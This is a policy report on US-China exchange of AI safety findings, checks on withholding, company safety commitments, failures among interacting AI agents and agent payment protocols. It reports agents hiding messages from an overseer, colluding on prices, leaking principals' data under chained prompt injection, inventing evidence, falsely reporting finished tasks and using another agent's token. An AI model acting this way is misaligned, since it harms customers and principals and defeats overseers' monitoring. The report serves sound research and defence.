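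Redaction can also fail when nobody has arranged a way to get the missing details to the people who need them. In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets omit key details. Scientists tracking the virus in the wild had good reason to want those details, and one difficulty in the debate was that no system existed for sharing them only with people who needed them. The board reversed its advice the following March after seeing revised papers, and both were published in full.

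In a staged release, those who can repair a flaw get the full report first, other affected organisations then get a summary, and the lesson is published after the repair. This is difficult between rival states. If Washington told Beijing about a flaw before American companies had repaired it, Chinese hackers could use it against them, but waiting would leave any Chinese models with the same flaw exposed. A reasonable compromise would be for Washington to send early advice on blocking the attack and withhold the exact prompts until the American repair was finished.

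A trusted intermediary can compare secrets without passing them on. The intermediary could be an institute in a country that both sides trust, or partly a machine. In a secure test environment, a developer supplies an encrypted model and an institute supplies an encrypted test. A sealed part of a computer chip decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the score, so neither side sees the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations suggesting that such environments can keep test questions private. China might still hesitate to trust a chip designed in America, and either side might suspect a backdoor in the software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in them, which could reduce the worry about backdoors.

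### Should the United States and China exchange safety knowledge?

Some former American officials support talks with China because the United States could learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

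That is a good reason for Washington to talk, but it gives Beijing just as much reason to say very little. If American officials treat safety talks as a chance to find weaknesses, China will probably send people who know few secrets. The argument is stronger when the aim is to learn how the other side thinks about risk, which both can reveal without exposing a particular system.

A less one-sided argument is that some dangers threaten both countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities to have an alert system, and don't have to trust each other first. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two countries define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. In September, 17 senators went further and urged President Trump to negotiate a formal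 agreement on guardrails and global testing standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

The case against sharing more is that knowledge will leak into products or weapons, and that one side will be more open than the other. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. An official who believes the accusation will be reluctant to give those companies a technique that improves a model's performance. China also has reason to be suspicious, since many Americans who call for safety also say openly that the United States must stay ahead.

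The state-owned China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, including incidents that are already public. The two sides would negotiate what each must disclose later. They could discuss the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, without revealing secrets. Engineers would learn little from discussing public facts, so the main benefit would be finding out whether the two sides describe an incident in the same way and whether the right people attend.

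At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggested more technical subjects that don't require either country to accept limits on its own AI. They include how to test for loss of control, how to test models that recognise when they're being tested, and how to build a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that a model can't escape. Sandboxes are an especially good place to start because both countries would be safer if neither let a model out by accident, and a better sandbox doesn't make the model inside it more capable.

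James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, does not think arms control is the right approach yet. He told the same audience that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic, which is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' view that written procedures carry low risk.

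### When does honesty pay?

A simple game-theory model shows why sensitive knowledge needs much better checks. Two rivals each make one new finding per round. When one shares a finding, the sender loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. Each rival values a gain in the next round at *d* times the same gain now, where *d* is less than 1. If one withholds a finding, the other detects this with probability *q*. If it does, it never shares again.

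If both always share, each gains *b* − *c* per round, and the whole series is worth:

V = (b − c) / (1 − d)

A rival that withholds one finding saves *c* today. But with probability *q* it loses all future exchanges, which are worth *d*V today. Honesty therefore pays if *c* is no larger than *qd*V. Substituting for V gives the lowest detection rate that makes honesty worthwhile:

q ≥ c(1 − d) / (d(b − c))

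Suppose *b* is 4 and *d* is 0.8. If a rival loses 1 by sharing, as it might with basic incident facts, *q* must be at least 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 3), or about 0.08, which means catching one withheld finding in twelve. If it loses 3, as it might with the details of a safeguard, *q* must be at least 0.6 ÷ (0.8 × 1), or 0.75. This supports Chan's idea of starting with information that rivals lose little by sharing.

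False accusations make honesty less attractive. Let *f* be the probability that sharing ends by mistake in a round when both sides were honest. Future exchanges are then worth less, because they may end anyway, and withholding increases the chance of an end only by *q* − *f*. The condition becomes:

q ≥ f + c(1 − d + df) / (d(b − c))

| Cost of sharing | Minimum *q*, no false accusations | Minimum *q*, 5% per round | Minimum *q*, 10% per round |
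|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Impossible |

Mistakes of this kind are likely. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and a suspicious rival could easily have mistaken such a delay for concealment. One remedy is to suspend sharing instead of ending it, but this weakens the punishment. With a suspension of three rounds and no false accusations, the minimum detection rate *q* rises from 0.08 to 0.17 when sharing costs 1. When sharing costs 3, no detection rate is high enough.

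The model assumes that both sides have the same, unchanging costs and benefits, that the exchange has no fixed end, and that each side cares only about its own gains. Real rivals also care about each other's gains. If a country counts a quarter of its rival's benefit as its own loss, its cost rises from 1 to 2, and the minimum *q* rises from 0.08 to 0.25. Benefits may be unequal too. A leading country that gains only 2 from each exchange, at a cost of 1, also stays honest only if *q* is at least 0.25.

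The value of *d* depends partly on politics. If both sides think the talks may soon collapse, or that one of them is about to win the race, future exchanges matter less. With *d* at 0.5, the minimum *q* is 0.33 for a cost of 1, and honesty is never the better choice for a cost of 3. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the numbers only illustrate how the quantities affect each other.

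### How could each side catch the other withholding?

Victims sometimes discover withheld incidents themselves. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models on its own, but Services Australia learned about the break-in at its own systems from OpenAI. Findings from internal tests have no victim to notice them, so they need other checks.

**Audits.** An auditor could compare a developer's internal log of incidents and test results with the findings it has shared. Few developers are ready for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and seven received zero for involving internal auditors. Audits also need a clear standard. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework it wrote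 for California's law, because the framework commits it to so little. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting rules and a government agency oversees the board.

A rival state is unlikely to let foreign auditors read such a log, but cryptography may help with part of the problem. Bucknall and colleagues describe verifiable audits, which let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. In some designs, a developer can prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the model. The proof would expose a false score, but not a test that the developer ran but didn't report.

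**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know about a finding that no outsider could discover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI) set up and publish whistleblowing policies. It credits Meta with a reasonable policy but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Whistleblowers are probably more likely to expose an American company than a Chinese one, so China may have a better chance of learning about American concealment than the United States has of learning about Chinese concealment. An employee who went straight to a rival government could face prosecution for spying. Reporting to the employee's own government would be safer, but that government could then decide to keep the finding secret.

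**Outside tests** have the opposite bias. American institutes can test downloadable Chinese models without asking, but the leading American developers do not offer their best models in China, so a reciprocal exchange would need to give Chinese testers some supervised access. Reciprocal testing is difficult even between two American rivals. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which tested each other's models in 2025, nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026.

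**Checks on computing.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Under a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the declared runs. If 1% of the chips had been used for a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

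This calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with them. Bucknall and colleagues say the technology is at an early stage and suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. They also warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar worry by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a set resolution. Chip inspectors could likewise use a device that both sides had approved and that recorded only the fingerprints. But a sound technical design doesn't guarantee a lasting agreement. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

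Checks on computing are better suited to an agreement that limits training than to one on sharing safety findings. They can show that a country trained a model it had not declared, but not whether a developer has hidden a dangerous test result or an escaped agent.

Several weak checks can catch more together than any one of them would alone. Suppose that audits would catch 20% of withheld findings, whistleblowers 10% and outside tests 30%, independently of one another. Together they would catch 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about half. In the model, that is enough for findings where the loss from sharing is 2, but not where it is 3. The combined share would be lower if all three checks tended to miss the same findings, such as those about unreleased models.

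### How well have companies kept earlier promises?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, checked the 16 original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that most had not met every part of the commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, later found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published frameworks. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that two of the seven signatories it examined, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not published a framework.

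Publishing a framework is the easiest part to check. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

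The scores measure only what companies have written. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or may ignore it. Vague phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to tell whether a company is following its framework.

A precise promise is much easier to check than a vague one. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could spot the conflict only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

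Other cases are harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. In Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release. Anthropic's new policy, published the same month, dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

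Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The same pressure could discourage honest sharing, because a company would lose sales if admitting to a dangerous ability forced it to slow down.

Evidence on sharing itself comes mainly from earlier voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including one to share information about risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to one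 with public evidence of disclosing information on risks. Nine had shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with the government, because of their testing agreements with the American safety institute.

These figures probably understate how much companies shared, since a confidential warning leaves no public trace. The White House also had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment, for example six months after making it.

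Companies still differ widely in what they promise to tell governments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had written procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information with governments about models posing a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, 16 days before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

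## What goes wrong when AI systems of different organisations interact?

Agents that behave well on their own can still cause harm together. They may fail to coordinate, get in each other's way, or cooperate when they should compete. A bad instruction can also pass from one organisation's agent to another's. Researchers have produced all these failures in tests, but there is much less evidence from ordinary use.

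*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case from 2011, in which two sellers' pricing bots on Amazon ended up offering the same biology textbook for about $24 million. One bot always set its price slightly below its rival's, while the other set its price about 27% above, probably because its owner had no copy and would have had to buy one. Either rule would have been harmless against an ordinary shop, but together they raised both prices by about 27% with each update.

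Neither seller could have found this fault by testing its own bot alone. Testing combinations takes far more work. Testing 100 different agents individually takes 100 tests, but those agents form 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three or four. The owners would also need access to each other's agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents.

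### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three types, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and newer agents could tell each other which way they were going. Miscoordination should therefore become less common as models improve, except where agents have no time to communicate.

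Conflict happens when agents have partly different goals and miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would turn customers away and then stand half empty. In a 2024 test called GovSim, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

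Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when rival sellers keep prices high. It could also defeat safety measures that use one model to watch another. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The experimenters had told the models to hide the messages, so the result is evidence that they can conspire, not that they tend to. More capable models may make both conflict and collusion worse, because they are also better at pursuing selfish or secret aims.

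Seven risk factors make these failures more likely. In the table below, the trading case comes from a simulation and the textbook case from a real market. The others are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | What it means | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another doesn't | A trading agent learns to manipulate a financial benchmark that other traders rely on |
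| Network effects | Small errors spread widely, or many agents fail in the same way | Hundreds of companies use agents that run on one model, and all of them misread the same invoice |
| Selection pressures | Competition rewards bad behaviour | Shops keep whichever pricing agent earns the most, even if it does so by avoiding competition |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | Two bots push up the price of a textbook to $24 million |
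| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't take back a threat | A system built to retaliate automatically responds to a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A group can do something that no member could do alone | An attacker divides a harmful task among several models, and each sees only a harmless part |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new ways in | An instruction hidden in a supplier's document takes over a customer's agent |

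### Agents that shop for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, describes a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to order particular dishes from a restaurant with particular amenities, or hire a suitable contractor, at the lowest price. The agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay.

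When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary search, and giving them more options usually made customers' outcomes worse. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

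One reason may be that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The researchers estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over replying third, though the smallest advantage they report was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices.

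Some businesses in the experiment also cheated by putting fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, while prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business. The customers and restaurants were imaginary, though, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, customers who kept getting bad meals would probably change their agent or its instructions.

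An experiment with real goods went much better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them for a week, with $100 each to spend. The agents negotiated without checking with the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants generally thought the deals were fair, although one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

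In two parallel runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across the runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. A company with a weaker agent could therefore lose a little money on every contract without noticing. This was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic notes that agents working for competing corporations may face very different incentives.

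### Can pricing agents collude without being told to?

In the best-known experiment on pricing, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024) gave each of two rival firms a GPT-4 agent instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each.

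Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, though neither included a suggestion to cooperate with the rival. One version included a reminder that profit was the goal, and the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would have. The other included a note that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first.

Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war, which hinted at the cause. To test whether such worries affected prices, the researchers reran the simulation from earlier rounds, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices. This makes commercial sense because a seller has little reason to cut prices if it expects its rival to match every cut. In a version of the study dated August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

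High prices may be less stable in messier markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, that varied the number of sellers and how alike they were. In the table, "patient" agents are those told to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
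| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Real competitors will often differ in their data and goals, so the 22% from two identical agents may be too pessimistic. But the table does not show that variety reliably protects customers. A large and a small model kept prices almost as high as two equal ones, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers did even more harm than two, though they took longer to settle on high prices.

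*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where the products were identical and the cheapest seller got every sale. Older pricing algorithms usually end up charging close to cost in such markets. Language-model agents kept prices high if they set a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that worked from summaries and changed their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds gradually lowered their prices towards cost.

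The researchers then changed these features one at a time, in a market with less similar products. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. A regulator who reads only an agent's instructions could therefore miss the main cause of high prices. Keppo and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They see their results on unequal data as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose rent-setting software relied on information from competing landlords.

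Agents don't always raise prices. In Bichler and colleagues' study, agents working from summaries earned 71–72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four older algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. Companies would therefore have a reason to adopt such agents even if they didn't expect collusion. Later prices depend on what their rivals adopt.

Agents that can talk to each other may fix prices more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs. In a simulated vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Such a deal between human managers would clearly be illegal price-fixing.

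The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, stations that did so increased their margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted the software. The study had to infer which stations used algorithms from sudden changes in how they set prices. Airlines such as Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but too recently for large public studies of its effects.

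### How a bad instruction travels

Prompt injection works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from ordinary information. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a document that a supplier's agent reads. The agent follows the instruction and copies it into an order confirmation. The customer's agent reads the confirmation, which comes from a trusted partner, and passes the instruction on to its own partners. The attacker has never contacted the customer, whose records show only a message from its usual supplier.

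Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people (their principals). The agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, and had been exchanging messages and building reputations for weeks. In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message that told it to reveal its principal's private data and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group received the message and revealed their principals' data. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits, and used over 100 model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

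False information spread in a similar way. The researchers got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to agree. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. An agent that called the thread a "witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes. In another test, an attacker used three fake auditor accounts that vouched for one another, so agents that tried to check a request for information asked the attacker's other accounts. Many agents complied with the request. A small fraction of agents on the platform developed security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

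Microsoft contrasts these results with its marketplace study, in which the best models were nearly immune to prompt injection. This suggests a network is harder to defend than a single purchase, but the two studies also used different models and attacks. In simulations with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that an attack could reach 60–80% of assistants through files their users shared, in chains of up to eight steps.

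### The arithmetic of spread

Epidemiologists measure spread with the basic reproduction number, R. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) defines it as the average number of new cases that one infectious individual causes when everybody else is still susceptible. An epidemic can grow only if R is above 1. For agents, a simple version is:

R = number of agents contacted × probability of passing on the instruction

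If an infected agent contacts 10 others and infects each with probability 0.15, it infects 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 others on average, so R is 1.5. Those lead to 2.25 more, then about 3.4, and so on. If organisations install a check on incoming messages that halves the probability to 0.075, R falls to 0.75 and the instruction dies out. The check doesn't have to be perfect, because in this example blocking more than a third of infections brings R below 1.

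However, the check's effect depends on how many organisations use it. If only half do, the average probability is 0.1125 and R is 1.125, so the instruction still spreads.

| Who uses the check | R | Average total infected after ten rounds, including the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 171 |
| Half of organisations | 1.125 | 21 |
| Everybody | 0.75 | 4 |

More than two-thirds of organisations would need to install the check to bring R below 1. Because the check also protects an organisation's partners, some organisations may leave the expense to others, just as developers may leave it to their rivals to share safety findings. Extra contacts can also cancel the benefit. If agents start contacting 20 others instead of 10, R goes back up to 1.5 even if every organisation has installed the check.

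These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot at the start. Even with R at 1.5, an instruction that begins with one agent has about a 37% chance of dying out by itself. (This is the smaller solution of *s* = (0.85 + 0.15*s*)¹⁰, where *s* is the chance of dying out.) A tester who plants one instruction and sees it disappear therefore can't conclude that the network is safe.

The calculation also assumes that every agent contacts new, equally vulnerable agents. In practice, an agent and its partners often share contacts. *Epidemic reproduction numbers in spatial networks* (2026) finds that R is lower in networks with many triangles, in which two contacts of the same individual are also in contact with each other. But an average can hide a group of agents that are much more vulnerable than the rest. If most agents ignore an instruction but those running on one popular model always obey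 it, it could spread quickly among those agents.

### What has happened outside simulations?

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents with different owners interacted in public. The network opened in late January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Sign-ups later passed two million, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Meta bought the network in March, according to a Reuters story cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

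Researchers disagree about what the agents were doing on Moltbook. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that most of this was a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour, with no sustained exchange. *Let There Be Claws* adds that the network's novelty and rapid growth raise doubts about the data.

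Even shallow imitation could matter, because many of these agents are also used outside the network. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they work as personal assistants and coding tools. An agent that picks up a careless habit from a post might repeat it when handling its owner's files. But following a forum's customs in posts won't necessarily change how an agent handles email.

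*Agents of Chaos* (2026) looked more directly at harmful behaviour. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in a live laboratory interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of files. The 11 cases described include agents obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information and picking up unsafe practices from one another. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Such a report could do further damage between organisations. For instance, if a supplier's agent wrongly confirms that it has cancelled an order, the customer's agent may buy the same goods elsewhere. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study does not show how common they are.

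The evidence on each problem comes from different kinds of places. A dash means that these studies offer no clear case.

| Problem | Ordinary use | Live tests and trials | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to coordinate | — | — | Driving test |
| Depleting a shared resource | — | — | GovSim |
| Prices above the competitive level | German petrol stations, with older algorithms | — | Several language models |
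| Runaway reactions | Amazon textbook, with simple bots | — | — |
| Unequal bargaining | — | Project Deal | — |
| Spread of bad instructions | — | Microsoft's internal platform | Assistants that share files |

Most confirmed cases from ordinary use involve simple software, while the evidence on language-model agents comes mainly from tests. This may be because businesses have only recently begun to let such agents interact, or because some failures go undetected in the monitoring gap between organisations.

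Agents from different developers have also affected each other by accident. During the British AI Security Institute's test in July, for example, an OpenAI model used another agent's access token.

### Are these just ordinary failures?

A sceptic could argue that very little of this is new. Microsoft Research itself compares its forwarded message to a computer worm, the false accusations to fake grassroots campaigns, and the three auditors to a long-known attack that uses false identities. Companies watched each other's prices and avoided price wars long before they had computers. A price limit would have fixed the textbook bots without any theory of multi-agent risk. Other problems may come from poor design. For example, a shopping agent that takes the first offer could be made to wait for three.

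Sceptics are right about many of the remedies. Activity limits stopped Microsoft's worm, and hiding rivals' prices made pricing agents more competitive. They can also fairly object that experimenters often choose conditions in which agents are likely to fail, such as a market with only two identical sellers.

But familiar problems can be harder to fix when they involve agents. A traditional worm exploits a specific flaw in a program, which engineers can repair. Microsoft's worm exploited the agents' tendency to follow instructions from other agents, which also makes them useful. A filter that blocks one wording may miss another, and an agent that ignores every outside request can't do business with anyone.

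Ordinary safety engineering also relies on someone being responsible for the whole system. A bank can test its own programs together and switch them off if something goes wrong. No one can do that with agents from 50 companies, and there may be no single faulty agent to switch off. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research on how correlated failures can arise even when every agent follows the rules that apply to it.

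Competition law has a similar gap. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, customers would have paid nearly as much as a cartel would charge, but each firm had given its agent a lawful instruction. An American prosecutor might therefore be unable to show that the firms had an agreement.

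## How do agents from different organisations identify and authorise each other?

Agents from different organisations mostly identify each other the same way websites and apps do, with digital signatures and access tokens. Newer payment protocols add signed limits on what an agent may buy. These methods can show whose agent placed an order and whether the order was within the signed limits. They work less well when one agent passes work to another, and they can't rule out that someone deceived the agent.

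Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An access token is a string of characters that lets a program use certain parts of a service for a limited time.

### Three protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database. Its current version, dated 28 July 2026, uses OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without revealing their password. An authorisation server issues a token, and the tool's server checks it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens meant for any other server, so a token for the stock database can't be used to access payroll records. Tokens also carry "scopes", such as permission to read files but not change them. Authorisation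 is optional in MCP, so a tool's server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone.

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026, with a minor update in May. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Each agent receives messages from other agents and tracks the work as a "task" with a status such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". A2A's specification requires an agent to authenticate every request, but each organisation decides what an authenticated caller may do.

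The Agentic AI Foundation, hosted by the non-profit Linux Foundation, governs both MCP and A2A. It took over A2A on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, covers purchases using mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group.

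Other protocols compete with AP2. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that agent payments could become fragmented, with inconsistent security and unclear accountability.

### A hospital buys gloves

Suppose a hospital needs 1,000 boxes of gloves. Its procurement manager allows a purchasing agent to spend up to €8,000 before Friday, then goes home. The agent finds a supplier whose sales agent it has never dealt with. If both sides used all three protocols, the purchase might go as follows.

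| Step | Message or credential | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The manager sets limits | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate, with the manager's signature | What the agent may buy and spend, and which key it will sign with |
| The purchasing agent finds the sales agent | Agent Card, at a standard address on the supplier's website | What the sales agent offers and how to log in |
| It checks the sales agent's identity | The website's security certificate, and the card's signature if it has one | That the card comes from the supplier's web domain |
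| It logs in | OAuth access token | That the purchasing agent may use the ordering service |
| It asks for gloves | A2A message, which opens a task | What the purchasing agent requested |
| The sales agent checks stock | MCP request, with a token for the stock database | That the sales agent may read the database |
| The supplier makes a firm offer | Checkout document, with the supplier's signature | The goods and price that the supplier offers |
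| The purchasing agent accepts | Closed Checkout Mandate and closed Payment Mandate, with the agent's signature | That the agent approved this particular order |
| The hospital's payment provider checks the payment | Payment token | That the payment is within the manager's limits |
| The supplier checks the order and takes payment | Both Checkout Mandates and the payment token | That the goods are within the manager's limits |
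| Both sides keep a record | Checkout Receipt and Payment Receipt | That the order and payment went through |

An open mandate sets limits, while a closed one approves a specific order. AP2 links the documents with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the text. If the supplier raised the price after making its offer, the new checkout document would not match the code in the closed mandates, and the payment should fail.

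AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the manager approves the limits must not depend on a language model, and ordinary code must check the mandates. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that a supplier that is unsure about an order can send it back for the manager to approve in person.

The spending limit goes to the payment provider, not the sales agent, so the sales agent doesn't learn that the hospital would have paid €8,000. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a supplier that processes its own payments might see the limit.

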